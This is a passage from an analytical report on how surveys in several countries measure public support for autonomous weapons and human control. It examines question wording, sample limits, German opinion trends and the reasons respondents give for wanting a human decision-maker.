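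The summary gives neither sample sizes nor effect sizes, and both findings depend on them. "No significant effect" could mean that people don't care who the enemy is, or that the study could not detect a difference of a few points. Showing that countries are similar is even harder. With 500 people reading each version in each country, and answers near 50 percent, the margin of error would be about 6 points for the effect of risk in one country and about 9 for the difference between two countries' effects. Effects of 20 points in Germany and 13 in Brazil would then not differ significantly, and could be reported as similar.

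Even so, the study makes it less likely that only Americans show the accuracy effect. It also suggests that pollsters need not worry much about whether the enemy in the question is a terrorist group or a hostile state, as long as every respondent reads about the same one.

Support for a strike may depend more on how much detail a question gives about the people under attack than on who they are. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, describes two earlier studies of US strikes by piloted drones. Changing the target's skin colour, location, sex or gender role did not raise support, but in both studies support was highest among respondents who read none of these details. Lushenko suggests that people may judge a strike differently once they can picture the target as a person. If the same holds for autonomous weapons, a question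 about "enemy units" will get more support than one about a man of 30 in a house.

### Which effects could reverse a majority

The table lists the effects in order of size, then those for which the studies' summaries give only a direction. The percentages for *Algorithmic Aversion?* after the initial 7 percent are the approximations calculated above.

| What the question adds | Study and country | Design | Support for autonomy or development | Change in points |
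|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone modestly riskier for civilians, compared with equal risk | *Algorithmic Aversion?*, US | Random groups, choice of two drones | 13% to 61% | +48 |
| Adversaries already developing AI for warfare | Brookings, US | Follow-up to the same people | 30% to 45% | +15 |
| Other nations develop the weapons first | Vigers and Lall, US | Apparently a follow-up | 39% to 53% | +14 |
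| Equal risk, compared with no information | *Algorithmic Aversion?*, US | Random groups, choice of two drones | 7% to 13% | +6 |
| Piloted drone much riskier, compared with modestly riskier | *Algorithmic Aversion?*, US | Random groups, choice of two drones | 61% to 66% | +5, within chance |
| Accountable officers | *Algorithmic Aversion?*, US | Random groups, choice of two drones | Roughly equal | None detected |
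| Troops protected, or weapons more effective | Horowitz, US | Random groups | 38% before | Up |
| Rivals or allies already developing the weapons | *AI on the Battlefield*, US | Random groups | Not given | Up |
| Information about targeting risks | Rosendorf and colleagues, four countries | Random groups | Not given | Similar in all four |
| Terrorist group or aggressive state as the enemy | Rosendorf and colleagues, four countries | Random groups | Not given | None detected |

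Only the information about accuracy reversed a majority. About 87 percent chose the pilot when the risks were equal, but about 61 percent chose the autonomous drone when the pilot was modestly more likely to hit civilians. No other single sentence in the table changed answers nearly as much. Part of that difference may come from the format, because this was the only study in the table that made respondents choose between two otherwise identical strikes.

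Mentioning rivals changed which side led in both surveys, but opponents were not a majority in either to begin with. They made up 48 percent of one sample and 39 percent of the other. In Horowitz's sample they led by only 10 points, so if 5 people in every 100 had switched sides, the result would have been a tie.

The result of the 28-country poll that Human Rights Watch published would be harder to overturn. If mentioning rivals had the same effect there as in the Gallup survey, opposition would fall from 62 percent to 46 and support would rise from 21 percent to 35. Opponents would no longer be a majority, but they would still lead by 11 points. This calculation assumes that people in all 28 countries would react as Americans do. Nobody has tested that assumption for rivals, though Rosendorf and colleagues have tested it for accuracy in four countries.

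## Comparing countries and years

The gap between two polls measures a change in opinion only if both used the same wording, answer options, interview mode and population, because a difference in any of these can also change the results.

Answer options matter because a poll that offers a middle answer records fewer opponents than one that doesn't, even if the same people take both. Interview mode, such as telephone or online, matters because online respondents can click "not sure" without admitting to an interviewer that they have no view. A description of the population includes the age limits and, for an international average, the list of countries.

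### Three results from Ipsos, and a fourth survey

The longest international series comes from Ipsos. The table shows its four surveys.

| Survey | Countries | Ages in most countries | Key phrase | Opposed | In favour | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 or 24 | 16–64 | "the use of autonomous weapons in war" | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Late 2018 | 26 | 16–64 | "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war" | 61% | 22% | 17% |
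| Late 2020 | 28 | 16–74 | As in 2018 | 61% or 62% | 21% | 17% |
| Autumn 2024 | 27 | 16–74 | Not in the release | Not in the release | Not in the release | Not in the release |

All three questions with known wording began by mentioning a UN review of the weapons and explained that humans select the targets of today's drones. Mines Action Canada's *New poll indicates that 55% of Canadians oppose autonomous weapons systems* quotes the 2017 question in full. That version described systems that "are capable of independently selecting targets". In 2018 Ipsos changed this to "would be capable" and added the word "lethal". Human Rights Watch acknowledged a slight revision. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives the 2018 text as the wording of all three surveys, but the Canadian quotation shows that the 2017 wording was different.

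The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, took the rise from 56 to 61 percent as a sign that public sentiment was "hardening". The addition of Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands in 2018 did not cause the rise, since the average of the published country figures is 61 percent with or without them.

The rise was very uneven, though, with opposition going up in 14 of the 23 countries that Human Rights Watch compared and down in the other nine. It rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, which together account for about 2 points of the 5-point overall rise, and fell by 10 in Russia. If the word "lethal" had caused the whole rise, opposition should have gone up a little nearly everywhere, unless the translations changed in different ways. The new wording therefore probably isn't the full explanation, but nobody can separate its effect from real changes in opinion, because Ipsos didn't randomly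 assign half the sample to each version of the question.

The 2017 country figures are also less certain than they look. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* gives a total of 11,500 respondents, but the approximate country samples it lists add up to about 18,000. If 11,500 is right, many of the country samples were smaller than stated.

The comparison between 2018 and 2020 is much better, because the question stayed the same. In the 26 countries that took part both times, average opposition went from 61.0 to 61.2 percent. That rise may come from the new age limit, because opposition increases with age. If people aged 65 to 74 made up a tenth of the 2020 sample and 71 percent of them were opposed, including them would have added about a point, and opposition among younger people would have fallen slightly.

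Ipsos reports 61 percent opposition to autonomous weapons for 2020, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reports 62. The 28 country figures listed in Human Rights Watch (2021) average 61.4, which supports the lower number. Press coverage of the February 2026 poll gave both 19 and 21 percent for German approval of autonomous weapons in 2021. One writer may have mistaken the average across all countries in the Ipsos survey, which was 21 percent support, for the German figure. Ipsos published those late-2020 results in February 2021.

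The fourth survey can't extend the series yet. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes interviews with 20,025 people for Lex International but gives no results. It links to a questionnaire, which anyone using the data should compare with the 2018 text, since the survey covered the development of the weapons as well as their use. The countries are those on the campaign's 2020 list except Russia, and leaving Russia out would have raised the 2020 average by only 0.1 points.

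### How far apart the countries are

In 2018, opposition ranged from 37 percent in India to 78 percent in Turkey. In 2020 it ranged from 36 percent in India to 76 percent in Sweden, and India was the only country where a majority (56 percent) supported the weapons.

India and Turkey are poor choices for the ends of a range because Ipsos interviews people online, and where fewer people have internet access, its panels are wealthier and better connected than the population. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of ...* (2019) lists ten such countries: Brazil, China, Colombia, India, Israel, Mexico, Peru, Russia, South Africa and Turkey. Among the other 16, opposition in 2018 ranged from 48 percent in Japan to 74 percent in Hungary and South Korea. In 2020, opposition in the countries with representative samples ranged from 47 percent in France to 76 percent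 in Sweden.

Low opposition doesn't always mean high support, so ranking countries by opposition alone can mislead. Japan and Brazil had nearly the same opposition in 2018, at 48 and 46 percent. But 36 percent of Brazilians supported the weapons, compared with 14 percent of Japanese, because more than a third of the Japanese sample was unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 77 percent of Japanese and 56 percent of Brazilians were opposed.

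Opposition in several countries also changed a lot between 2018 and 2020, while the average did not. Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* lists the largest increases, including 16 points in Brazil, 12 in Israel and 11 in Japan. It doesn't list the decreases, which were 12 points in France and 9 each in South Korea and the Netherlands, according to the published figures.

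Chance can explain some of these changes. Ipsos gives its online samples a "credibility interval" in place of a margin of error. In 2018, after adjusting for weighting, this was 5 points for 1,000 respondents and 6.5 for 500. If the 2020 intervals were similar, a country's result would have had to change by about 7 points with the larger sample, or 9 with the smaller, to stand out from chance. The French fall was big enough, but it could still reflect a change in who joined the panel. The larger swings in China and Brazil make that worth considering, since settled opinions don't usually rise and fall this much. Opposition in China rose by 24 points and then fell by 7, while in Brazil it fell by 6 and then rose by 16.

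### Comparing a ban with opposition to use

In October 2019 the campaign commissioned YouGov to ask people in ten European countries whether their country "should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Human Rights Watch (2019) reports that 73 percent said yes, 13 percent said no and 14 percent were unsure or preferred not to answer. Support ranged from 60 percent in Finland, where 28 percent did not know, to 81 percent in Ireland.

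Stop Killer Robots compared the 73 percent who favoured banning killer robots with the 61 percent who said in 2018 that they opposed the weapons' use. Its *New European poll shows 73% favour banning killer robots* acknowledges that the two questions measured different things, but still concludes that the results indicate "a clear and growing desire" for action.

The two surveys asked different questions and covered different sets of countries. Six countries took part in both: Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. In those six, opposition averaged 67 percent in 2018 and support for a ban averaged 75 percent in 2019, a gap of 8 points. So about a third of the overall 12-point gap comes from comparing different countries.

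The remaining 8-point difference probably comes from the change in question. When Ipsos asked people in these six countries about use again in 2020, average opposition was 65 percent, 2 points lower than in 2018. If opposition had really risen 8 points in one year, it would have had to fall 10 points in the next. Much more likely, some people who are unsure about the weapons themselves support a ban. Respondents also give up little by supporting work towards an international agreement, since it would bind other countries too.

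### Whether German opinion has shifted

German opposition in the Ipsos surveys was 72 percent in 2018 and 68 percent in 2020, a difference well within what chance could produce. Those are the last two German results from the same question. Later polls found lower opposition, but each used a different question.

The 2025 acatech finding that three in five Germans rejected AI control of autonomous weapons comes from an annual survey called TechnikRadar ("technology radar"). The polling company forsa asked 2,003 randomly selected people how far they agreed that using AI to control autonomous weapons is "sinnvoll" (sensible or useful). In acatech's *Was die Deutschen über Technik denken* (2025), 40 percent did not agree at all, 17 percent tended not to agree, 27 percent were ambivalent, 11 percent tended to agree and 7 percent agreed very strongly. The "three in five" is the 57 percent who did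 not agree at all or tended not to agree, while 18 percent agreed.

Researchers at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg and a defence institute ran another survey, for which the polling company Civey questioned 2,500 people across Germany online in the second half of 2025. Masuhr and Schaal (2026), in *Die Einschläge kommen näher* ("The impacts are getting closer"), report that 41 percent rejected "autonomous weapons systems (such as drones)" and 27 percent approved of them. When the question explicitly mentioned autonomous decisions to kill, rejection rose and approval fell by about 10 points each.

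The next table compares these results with those from February 2026, when 33 percent of Germans chose AI and 47 percent chose human control. The last column excludes people who chose neither.

| Poll | What Germans judged | Middle answer | Ages | For | Against | Against, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2018 | Use of lethal autonomous weapons in war | Only "not sure" | 16–64 | 14% | 72% | 84% |
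| acatech, 2025 | Whether AI control of autonomous weapons is sensible | Yes | 16 and over | 18% | 57% | 76% |
| Masuhr and Schaal, 2025 | Autonomous weapons "such as drones" | Yes | Adults | 27% | 41% | 60% |
| Masuhr and Schaal, 2025 | Autonomous decisions to kill | Yes | Adults | About 17% | About 51% | About 75% |
| Public First, 2026 | AI without full transparency, or human control | Unconfirmed | Adults | 33% | 47% | 59% |

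The last column falls from 84 percent to 59 in eight years, but wording can account for well over half of that fall. The two results from Masuhr and Schaal come from a single survey and differ by about 15 points. The example of drones may have led some people to think of remotely piloted aircraft, and the February question didn't ask anyone to approve or reject a weapon.

Masuhr and Schaal also describe the February question more fully than the press reports did. According to them, it told respondents that AI was less transparent and that humans decided more slowly. If so, the 47 percent chose human control after reading that it was slower, a trade-off that none of the earlier German questions posed. The wording still needs checking against Public First's tables, but this is the best indication so far that speed was part of the choice.

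The surveys' different age limits affect the comparison in the same direction as their different wording. Ipsos left out people over 65 in 2018, while in the TechnikRadar survey just under a third of that age group thought AI control sensible. If they made up a quarter of the TechnikRadar sample and 32 percent of them agreed, only about 13 percent of younger people agreed. That is close to the 14 percent of Germans under 65 who supported the weapons in 2018. The questions and answer options differ, so the match could be a coincidence, but it gives no sign of growing support among people under 65.

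A change in interview method seems a less likely cause. TechnikRadar moved from telephone to online interviews, and acatech found no visible effect on answers to the survey's long-running questions about technology. This finding is not conclusive, because a real change in opinion could have offset an effect of the new method. The Ipsos surveys were already online.

Comparing questions about different bans can make support seem to have collapsed. In 2019, 69 percent of Germans wanted their country to work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In the later Civey survey, only about a quarter wanted Germany to ban AI in weapons altogether. The Civey question covers far more systems, including software that helps a crew identify a target, and its wording suggests that Germany would give them up alone. Someone could easily support the first ban and oppose the second without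 having changed their mind.

There is no good evidence that German support for autonomous weapons rose from 14 percent to 33 percent. Opposition may have softened, particularly among older people, and the Lone Star polls found that Germans became more supportive of computer autonomy in missile defence between 2023 and 2024. But no published results from the same question asked before and after 2022 show that opposition softened.

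The brochure for the 2026 TechnikRadar, acatech's *What Germans think about technology* (2026), doesn't include the item on AI and autonomous weapons among its AI and security questions, so it provides no second result to compare, even though the survey's theme was security. The full results on acatech's website would show whether forsa asked the question again. On AI in private life, the brochure reports that 15 percent of respondents had no problem with AI making decisions for them and 6 percent thought AI tools made better decisions than they did.

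### The war, rearmament and distrust of the United States

Commentators who see a German shift can point to several plausible causes. Between the Ipsos surveys and the February poll, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made war in Europe easier to imagine, Germany began rearming, and Germans lost confidence in American protection. Over the same period, chatbots became part of everyday life and the question wording changed.

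The war has affected how threatened Germans feel. In the Civey survey, 60 percent regarded Russian foreign policy as a threat and 20 percent did not. Masuhr and Schaal expected acceptance of military AI to depend partly on such perceptions, but they described the answers without testing the link. Jungherr and colleagues did test it in their nine-country survey, and found that Germans who distrusted Russia more were slightly more favourable to military AI. Such a slight difference between individuals would not double support unless distrust had grown enormously.

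The TechnikRadar result is the clearest evidence against a large effect of the war. More than three years after the invasion, opponents of AI-controlled autonomous weapons still outnumbered supporters by three to one. acatech also found that Germans' basic attitudes to technology stayed largely stable through the pandemic and the war, but that finding is about general views, such as whether technology solves more problems than it creates, not about weapons.

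Rearmament has more support than autonomous weapons. In the 2025 survey, half of Germans favoured military research at universities for national defence, but only 18 percent found AI control of autonomous weapons sensible. Comparing voters by party suggests that the two opinions are largely separate. According to acatech, support for the research ranged from 27 percent among Left party voters to 68 percent among voters of the liberal FDP, while rejection of AI-controlled weapons was common across parties. In 2026, 63 percent wanted the armed forces to focus more on innovative weapons and technical superiority, which could include autonomous weapons, but also better radar or missiles with a human in the loop.

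Distrust of the United States is the hardest cause to test. Masuhr and Schaal report a steep fall in the share of Germans who consider the US a reliable protector. People who expect to fight without American help might want any weapon that makes up for a shortage of soldiers. Just over half of the Civey respondents thought it important for Germany to have its own military AI systems, though Masuhr and Schaal question whether respondents took "own" to mean German, European or NATO systems. None of these surveys shows that the people who lost trust in the US are the ones who accept autonomy.

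In the February poll, at most 22 percent of respondents in France, Britain and Canada chose AI, although these countries have watched the same war and have also had to reconsider their dependence on Washington. These events may have raised support in every country, which a single poll can't show, but they don't by themselves explain why Germany was at least 11 points ahead.

Two sets of data could settle much of this. The 2024 Ipsos survey included about 1,000 Germans, and if it used the 2018 question, their answers would allow a direct comparison between German opinion before the war and in its third year. Analysts would have to leave out respondents over 64 to match the earlier sample. Masuhr and Schaal's team plans to repeat its survey over the coming years, which would track any later change if the team keeps both the question that mentions drones and the one that mentions killing.

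## Finding out why people want a human involved

Two people may choose human control in a poll for different reasons. One thinks a machine should never decide to kill anyone, however well it performs. The other thinks today's software makes too many mistakes, and would let a machine decide once the software improved. Support for a human role should last as the technology advances if most respondents hold the first view, but it could fade within a few years if most hold the second.

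### Four explanations and what they predict

People might prefer a slower human decision because they believe that machines should not decide to kill, that someone must be answerable for a death, that the machine may be wrong, or that two judgements are safer than one. The table shows how each belief should affect people's answers when a question says the machine has an advantage and they accept that claim.

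| Belief | If the machine is faster | If the machine is more accurate than a person | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines should not decide to kill | No change | No change | A target with nobody in it |
| Someone must be answerable | No change | Little change, since any remaining mistake still needs someone to answer for it | A named person who answers for what the machine does |
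| The machine may be wrong | Little change, or more worry, because there is less time to stop a mistake | A switch to the machine | Evidence of accuracy that the respondent believes |
| Two judgements are safer than one | Depends on whether there is time for the second judgement | Still a wish for both | Evidence that the machine does better alone than with a person |

The first row is based on the assumption that a moral objection is an absolute rule. Carpenter argued against Horowitz on Duck of Minerva that people can have a moral objection and still set it aside to save lives, so a changed answer doesn't prove they never had one.

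As for the last row, a machine that is more accurate than a person can still do worse alone than the two do together. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft fly near an air-defence battery and the machine mistakes 20 of them for missiles. An operator who checks every recommendation and spots 90 percent of the mistakes cuts the 20 to 2. The operator can do this despite being less accurate overall, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes.

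Besides causing delay, the check leads to operators refusing some shots they should have approved. Suppose 1,000 real missiles arrive, the computer recognises 970, and the operator wrongly refuses 5 percent of those shots. About 49 more missiles then get through, on top of the 30 the computer missed. The check is probably worth having near a busy airport that rarely comes under attack, but it may not be during a mass attack.

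### The reasons people give

In 2018 Ipsos showed the 11,429 respondents who opposed autonomous weapons a list of concerns and asked which they shared. They most often chose "They'd cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Opponents made up 61 percent of the whole sample, and the last column of the table converts each result to a share of that sample.

| Concern | Share of opponents | Share of all respondents |
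|---|---|---|
| They would cross a moral line | 66% | 40% |
| They would be unaccountable | 54% | 33% |
| They would be subject to technical failures | 45% | 27% |
| They would be illegal | 21% | 13% |
| They would be too expensive | 10% | 6% |

Anyone quoting the 66 percent should therefore add that it describes only opponents. One table in the release gives 48 percent for accountability, but the text and another table give 54. When Ipsos reported on opponents' reasons again two years later, the figures for the first four concerns were 66, 53, 42 and 24 percent.

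Opponents picked about two concerns each. Between 20 and 54 percent of them picked both the moral line and accountability. The overlap is at least 20 percent because the two shares add up to 120 percent, and it can't exceed the smaller share, 54 percent. The published totals don't show how many opponents had only a moral objection.

A third of opponents did not pick the moral objection. If all of them became supporters, support would rise from 22 to 43 percent and opposition would fall to 40 percent. That is an extreme case, but it means that the 2018 majority against these weapons depended partly on people who had not picked the moral objection.

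The list also fits the four explanations poorly. It had no option for people who wanted a second judgement. "Technical failures" suggests a breakdown, but a weapon can work as designed and still mistake a farmer for a fighter, so the 45 percent may understate the worry about errors. Ticking a reason on a list is also easier than thinking of one.

Open questions avoid that last problem, but the answers depend on what people have just read. According to Good Authority, the vast majority of opponents in Carpenter's American survey wrote about moral and humanitarian concerns. Some gave practical reasons, such as terrorists hacking the weapons or a future tyrannical government using them against Americans, and a very small number feared a robot uprising.

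The Americans in *Algorithmic Aversion?* also explained their choice between a piloted and an autonomous drone. In the group that read no comparison of risks, most of those who chose the pilot wrote about mistakes. One did not believe AI was "advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet". Others gave moral reasons, saying that killing "needs to be done by human hands" or that "Humans have compassion, computers don't". Few mentioned responsibility.

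The two surveys' results probably differ largely because of the questions. Carpenter asked about a general trend, while everyone given the drone scenario read a warning that the strike might hit civilians by mistake, which probably prompted people to write about such mistakes.

### What came up in British focus groups

Focus groups let people raise their own concerns and respond to each other. For *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (2024), Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues held four online groups with 20 members of the UK public in May 2022. Each lasted about an hour. Participants discussed AI in general first, then which uses in defence they would accept and whom they would trust.

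Participants raised all four explanations. Every group wanted to keep some human decision-making, and several participants said they would not accept systems with "no human element". Participants repeatedly returned to accountability. One asked who would be responsible if an AI chose to bomb a compound that turned out to be a school: the programmer, the person overseeing the drone or "the people who were in the room". Others feared that a flawed program could start a war. One participant wanted a second judgement, preferring AI "accompanied with somebody who has an eye for these things".

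Participants also worried that programmers would pass on their own biases to the machine, yet they wanted a human to check the result. Hadlington and colleagues call this position somewhat paradoxical, but someone can consistently distrust the programmer who wrote the code years ago and trust an officer who can see what is happening now. The two views would conflict only if the officer were likely to share the programmer's biases.

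Many participants described AI as doing only what its programmers tell it to do. People who think this may feel that humans already control an autonomous weapon through its code, so they could choose "human control" in a poll without picturing an operator.

The study had only twenty participants, so it can show that some people hold a particular reason but not how common that reason is. The team recruited through a university's lists of research volunteers and social media, and no group covered ages 41 to 50. One member of the team worked for the UK government's defence laboratory, and the paper treats some public fears as misconceptions to correct. But it quotes participants at length, so readers can judge their reasoning for themselves.

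How often people cite accountability depends on the method. More than half of opponents picked it from the Ipsos list, and focus groups discussed it at length, but the Americans who explained their choice of drone rarely mentioned it. People seem to care about accountability once someone raises it, but not to think of it first. A poll that lists it as a reason will make it look more important than one that asks an open question.

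### Whether the reasons predict people's choices

The reason people give for wanting a human involved may not be their real reason. If they mainly fear mistakes, they should switch to the machine when it makes fewer mistakes. In the drone experiment many people switched, but about a third still chose the pilot even when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians.

The worry about errors has some basis. *Algorithmic Aversion?* mentions several incidents in which the Patriot missile-defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. But errors can't be the only reason people want a human. In the separate survey in which 300 Americans estimated the risks themselves, those who thought the two drones equally likely to hit the wrong target still tended to prefer the pilot. Since the estimates were their own, their preference can't have come from disbelieving a figure from the researchers.

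One possible reason is that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, as research in experimental psychology suggests, so a machine that errs as often as a human may still seem worse. Another possible reason is moral. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a remote pilot to do so. But 71 percent saw no difference between the two in terms of human dignity, which campaigners often argue that killing by machine violates. People can apparently feel that it is wrong for machines to kill without sharing the campaigners' explanation.

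The same survey asked people to compare the drones on eight points, including costs, accountability and ethics. Three beliefs predicted who chose the autonomous drone: that it was less likely to hit the wrong target, that it was more likely to complete the mission, and that killing by a program was more ethical. Beliefs about accountability did not predict the choice. However, this analysis covered only about 160 people. If about 7 percent of them chose the autonomous drone, as in the main experiment, the result depends on about 11 people's answers.

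Jungherr and colleagues cite 2026 research by Horowitz and the political scientist Sarah Maxey, which found that some opposition to lethal autonomy is a moral conviction and some depends on the outcomes people expect. The moral kind fits the nine-country survey, where principled opposition was associated with lower ratings of automatic defence but not of military AI in general.

*AI in the Sky* reports three studies that separated what people want an attacker to do from whom they blame afterwards. Participants read about a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone that had to decide whether to strike a terrorist compound. The strike risked killing a child, but calling it off risked a terrorist attack. More than 80 percent said the attacker should launch the missile, whether it was a human or a machine. But they assigned blame differently for humans and machines, apparently because they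 made different assumptions about the social structures around them.

These results leave out many people, because only 51 percent were comfortable making moral judgements about the autonomous drone, compared with 72 percent for the AI. Some of the others may have felt that a machine isn't something anyone can blame, which would be a strong form of the worry about accountability. People can also agree that a machine should launch a missile in a particular case without agreeing that it should make the decision.

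Military officers seem to weigh the reasons against each other. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) surveyed about 100 senior officers at two US war colleges. Each rated nine versions of an AI-enhanced military technology, which varied in precision, supervision, oversight and other features. The officers trusted a system more when it was precise, supervised by humans and used in compliance with international law. Their trust fell sharply when it carried out lethal attacks autonomously. Legal compliance mattered even when the system contributed more to the mission.

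One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Accountability mattered a lot to that officer but wasn't an absolute requirement, since enough accuracy could make up for the missing human. Lushenko's respondents were a convenience sample, and future generals may think about these questions quite differently from the public.

### What medicine and other fields can add

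Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how popular a second judgement can be. In March the university telephoned 1,397 randomly selected US adults and asked what they would prefer if it were "proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human" at reading medical scans. Eighty-one percent wanted both an AI and a human, 14 percent only a human and 3 percent only the AI. In every generation and party group, at least 71 percent chose both.

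Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign of distrust in AI. That may be part of it, since 76 percent of the same sample thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. But someone who fully believes the AI is better could also reasonably give this answer. The question described the AI as more accurate than a human, which leaves open whether the two together would be more accurate still. It also included no delay or other drawback, so respondents gave up nothing by choosing both.

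The result carries over to some weapons decisions better than others. If an AI and a doctor disagree about a scan, the patient can usually have another test. Officers who review a list of targets over several hours can likewise ask for more information before anyone dies. The operator of a missile-defence battery with 2 seconds left has no time to do so, and holding fire may be as deadly as firing. A preference for having both an AI and a doctor read medical scans is therefore weak evidence that people would want an operator to approve each shot in missile defence.

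In the same poll, 51 percent opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. The release describes this question as a choice between support and opposition, with no option for using both AI and a human. Many opponents might have chosen that option if it had been offered, so the result doesn't show that people want AI to help doctors but not soldiers.

Americans also resist AI authority when no lives are at stake. In a Quinnipiac poll, 80 percent said they would be unwilling to have a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedule. Some of the reluctance to let machines make weapons decisions may therefore be a general dislike of taking decisions away from people, which would not show up in a survey that listed only reasons about killing.

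The psychologists Bigman and Gray tested this more directly in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, using nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. People disliked machines making morally relevant decisions in all four fields, partly because they saw machines as unable to fully think or feel. In two of the studies, people objected even when the decision turned out well, which fear of errors can't easily explain.

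Three further studies tested ways to make such decisions more acceptable, which were limiting the machine to giving advice, making it seem more capable of feeling, and making it seem more expert. The aversion was hard to eliminate. Some of the decisions were military, so these findings apply more directly to weapons than those about medical scans do. But people who dislike machine decisions in an experiment won't necessarily accept a worse outcome to avoid them, and in the drone experiment most people accepted the machine when it reduced the risk to civilians.

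Many studies have also examined "algorithm aversion", the tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm performs better. According to the review in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, researchers have linked it to seeing an algorithm make a mistake and to the task's complexity and type. The reasons vary by field. Patients, for instance, prefer human doctors partly because they think an algorithm can't take account of what is unique about them.

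Some of this should apply to weapons. A respondent who has recently read about a drone hitting the wrong building may trust machines less, even if human pilots make the same mistake more often. The patients' reason applies less well, because individual circumstances matter only when the target is a person. It might explain why someone would accept an automatic battery that shoots down missiles but reject a weapon that hunts suspects.

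People can resist even advice from a machine when the subject is moral. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four preregistered studies by Myers and Everett (2025), with 2,604 participants. People expected artificial moral advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to judge an action by its total benefits and harms, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned this way. Targeting software makes a similar calculation when it weighs likely civilian deaths against a military gain. A respondent could therefore object to the software even if it only advises, however accurate its estimates are.

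### If the operator simply accepts the machine's advice

Critics can object that people who want a human involved overrate what the human does. Operators often defer to machines, a tendency called automation bias. Jungherr and colleagues summarise research suggesting that people who monitor automated systems lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in when something goes wrong. Time pressure and complexity can make this worse in war. The testimony about Lavender suggests that some human approvals were a formality.

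Deference to the computer undermines the case for two judgements. In the earlier example, an operator who checked every recommendation cut the number of friendly aircraft shot down from 20 to 2. If the operator checks only one recommendation in five and approves the rest without looking, they catch only 18 percent of the computer's mistakes. The battery still shoots down about 16 friendly aircraft, even though most of the delay remains.

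Even careful operators can miss a computer's mistakes if they rely on the same information it does. If a damaged airliner looks like a missile on the radar, both may misidentify it, so the operator's judgement is less of an independent check.

Operators' deference to machines is also a problem for people who think machines should not decide to kill. If the operator approves whatever appears on the screen, the machine has in effect made the decision. In their view, the operator's approval then hides the machine's role without limiting it. None of the polls described so far told respondents how often operators defer, so they don't show how many people would still value human approval if they knew.

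Defenders of the human role can reply that accountability justifies it even when the operator rarely catches a mistake, because software can't be held accountable, however accurate it is. Soldiers who know they will have to answer for a strike have a reason to check it, refuse it or complain that they are working too fast. After a mistake, investigators can question them and a court can punish them. Victims' families can at least demand an explanation from someone who took part in the decision.

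The reply has a weakness. Critics of autonomous weapons themselves argue that it is unfair to hold people responsible for outcomes they could neither control nor foresee, and this principle covers an operator who had 2 seconds to decide. If the army punishes that operator, he or she may become a scapegoat for the commanders who bought the system, set the pace and cut the staff.

A better version of the reply places responsibility higher up. *Algorithmic Aversion?* summarises the philosopher Marcus Schulzke's argument that responsibility is already shared in armed forces, because civilian and military leaders constrain what individual soldiers do. On his view, commanders and programmers would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does to the extent that they failed to do what was necessary to prevent harm.

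But this version of the accountability argument supports a human in the loop only in some cases. An operator who has the time and information to refuse an attack can fairly be held responsible for approving it, so accountability is a good reason to require approval when officers review a list of targets. In last-second missile defence, accountability is a better reason to hold a commander responsible for switching the battery on and setting its limits than to require an operator's approval. Someone whose main concern is accountability could therefore accept an autonomous weapon, as long as a person with real power over its use had to answer for what it did.

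## Writing and testing a better question

A better question has to distinguish between kinds of human control and offer answers that don't push people towards one of them. Two American polls from early 2026 show how much the answer options and a few small words can affect the results.

### How 75 percent and 57 percent came from one sample

The polling company Morning Consult questioned 2,200 US adults between 6 and 8 March for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which argues for more oversight of military AI. The table shows four of the questions.

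| Question, shortened | For the human role | Against it | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: lethal decisions should involve "meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely" to AI | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Should AI weapons "ever be allowed to decide on their own when to take a human life"? | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Support or oppose requiring an operator's approval before an AI-powered system can take a life | 72% | 13% | 15% |
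| Should US military policy require that approval? | 73% | 13% | 15% |

The same person could agree with both of the first two statements. "Entirely" rules out only the extreme case in which humans have no part in the decision. Someone who would let a battery shoot down missiles unaided, within limits set by an officer, could therefore agree with the first statement, but would also have to accept the second, because "ever" covers even a single exception. At least 4 percent of the sample agreed with both, since 75 and 29 add up to 104, and as many as 29 percent may have.

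Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, could produce the same gap even if no respondent thought about exceptions. Respondents who agree with both statements are counted as favouring the human in the first question and the machine in the second. If 18 in every 100 did so, they would account for the whole 18-point difference.

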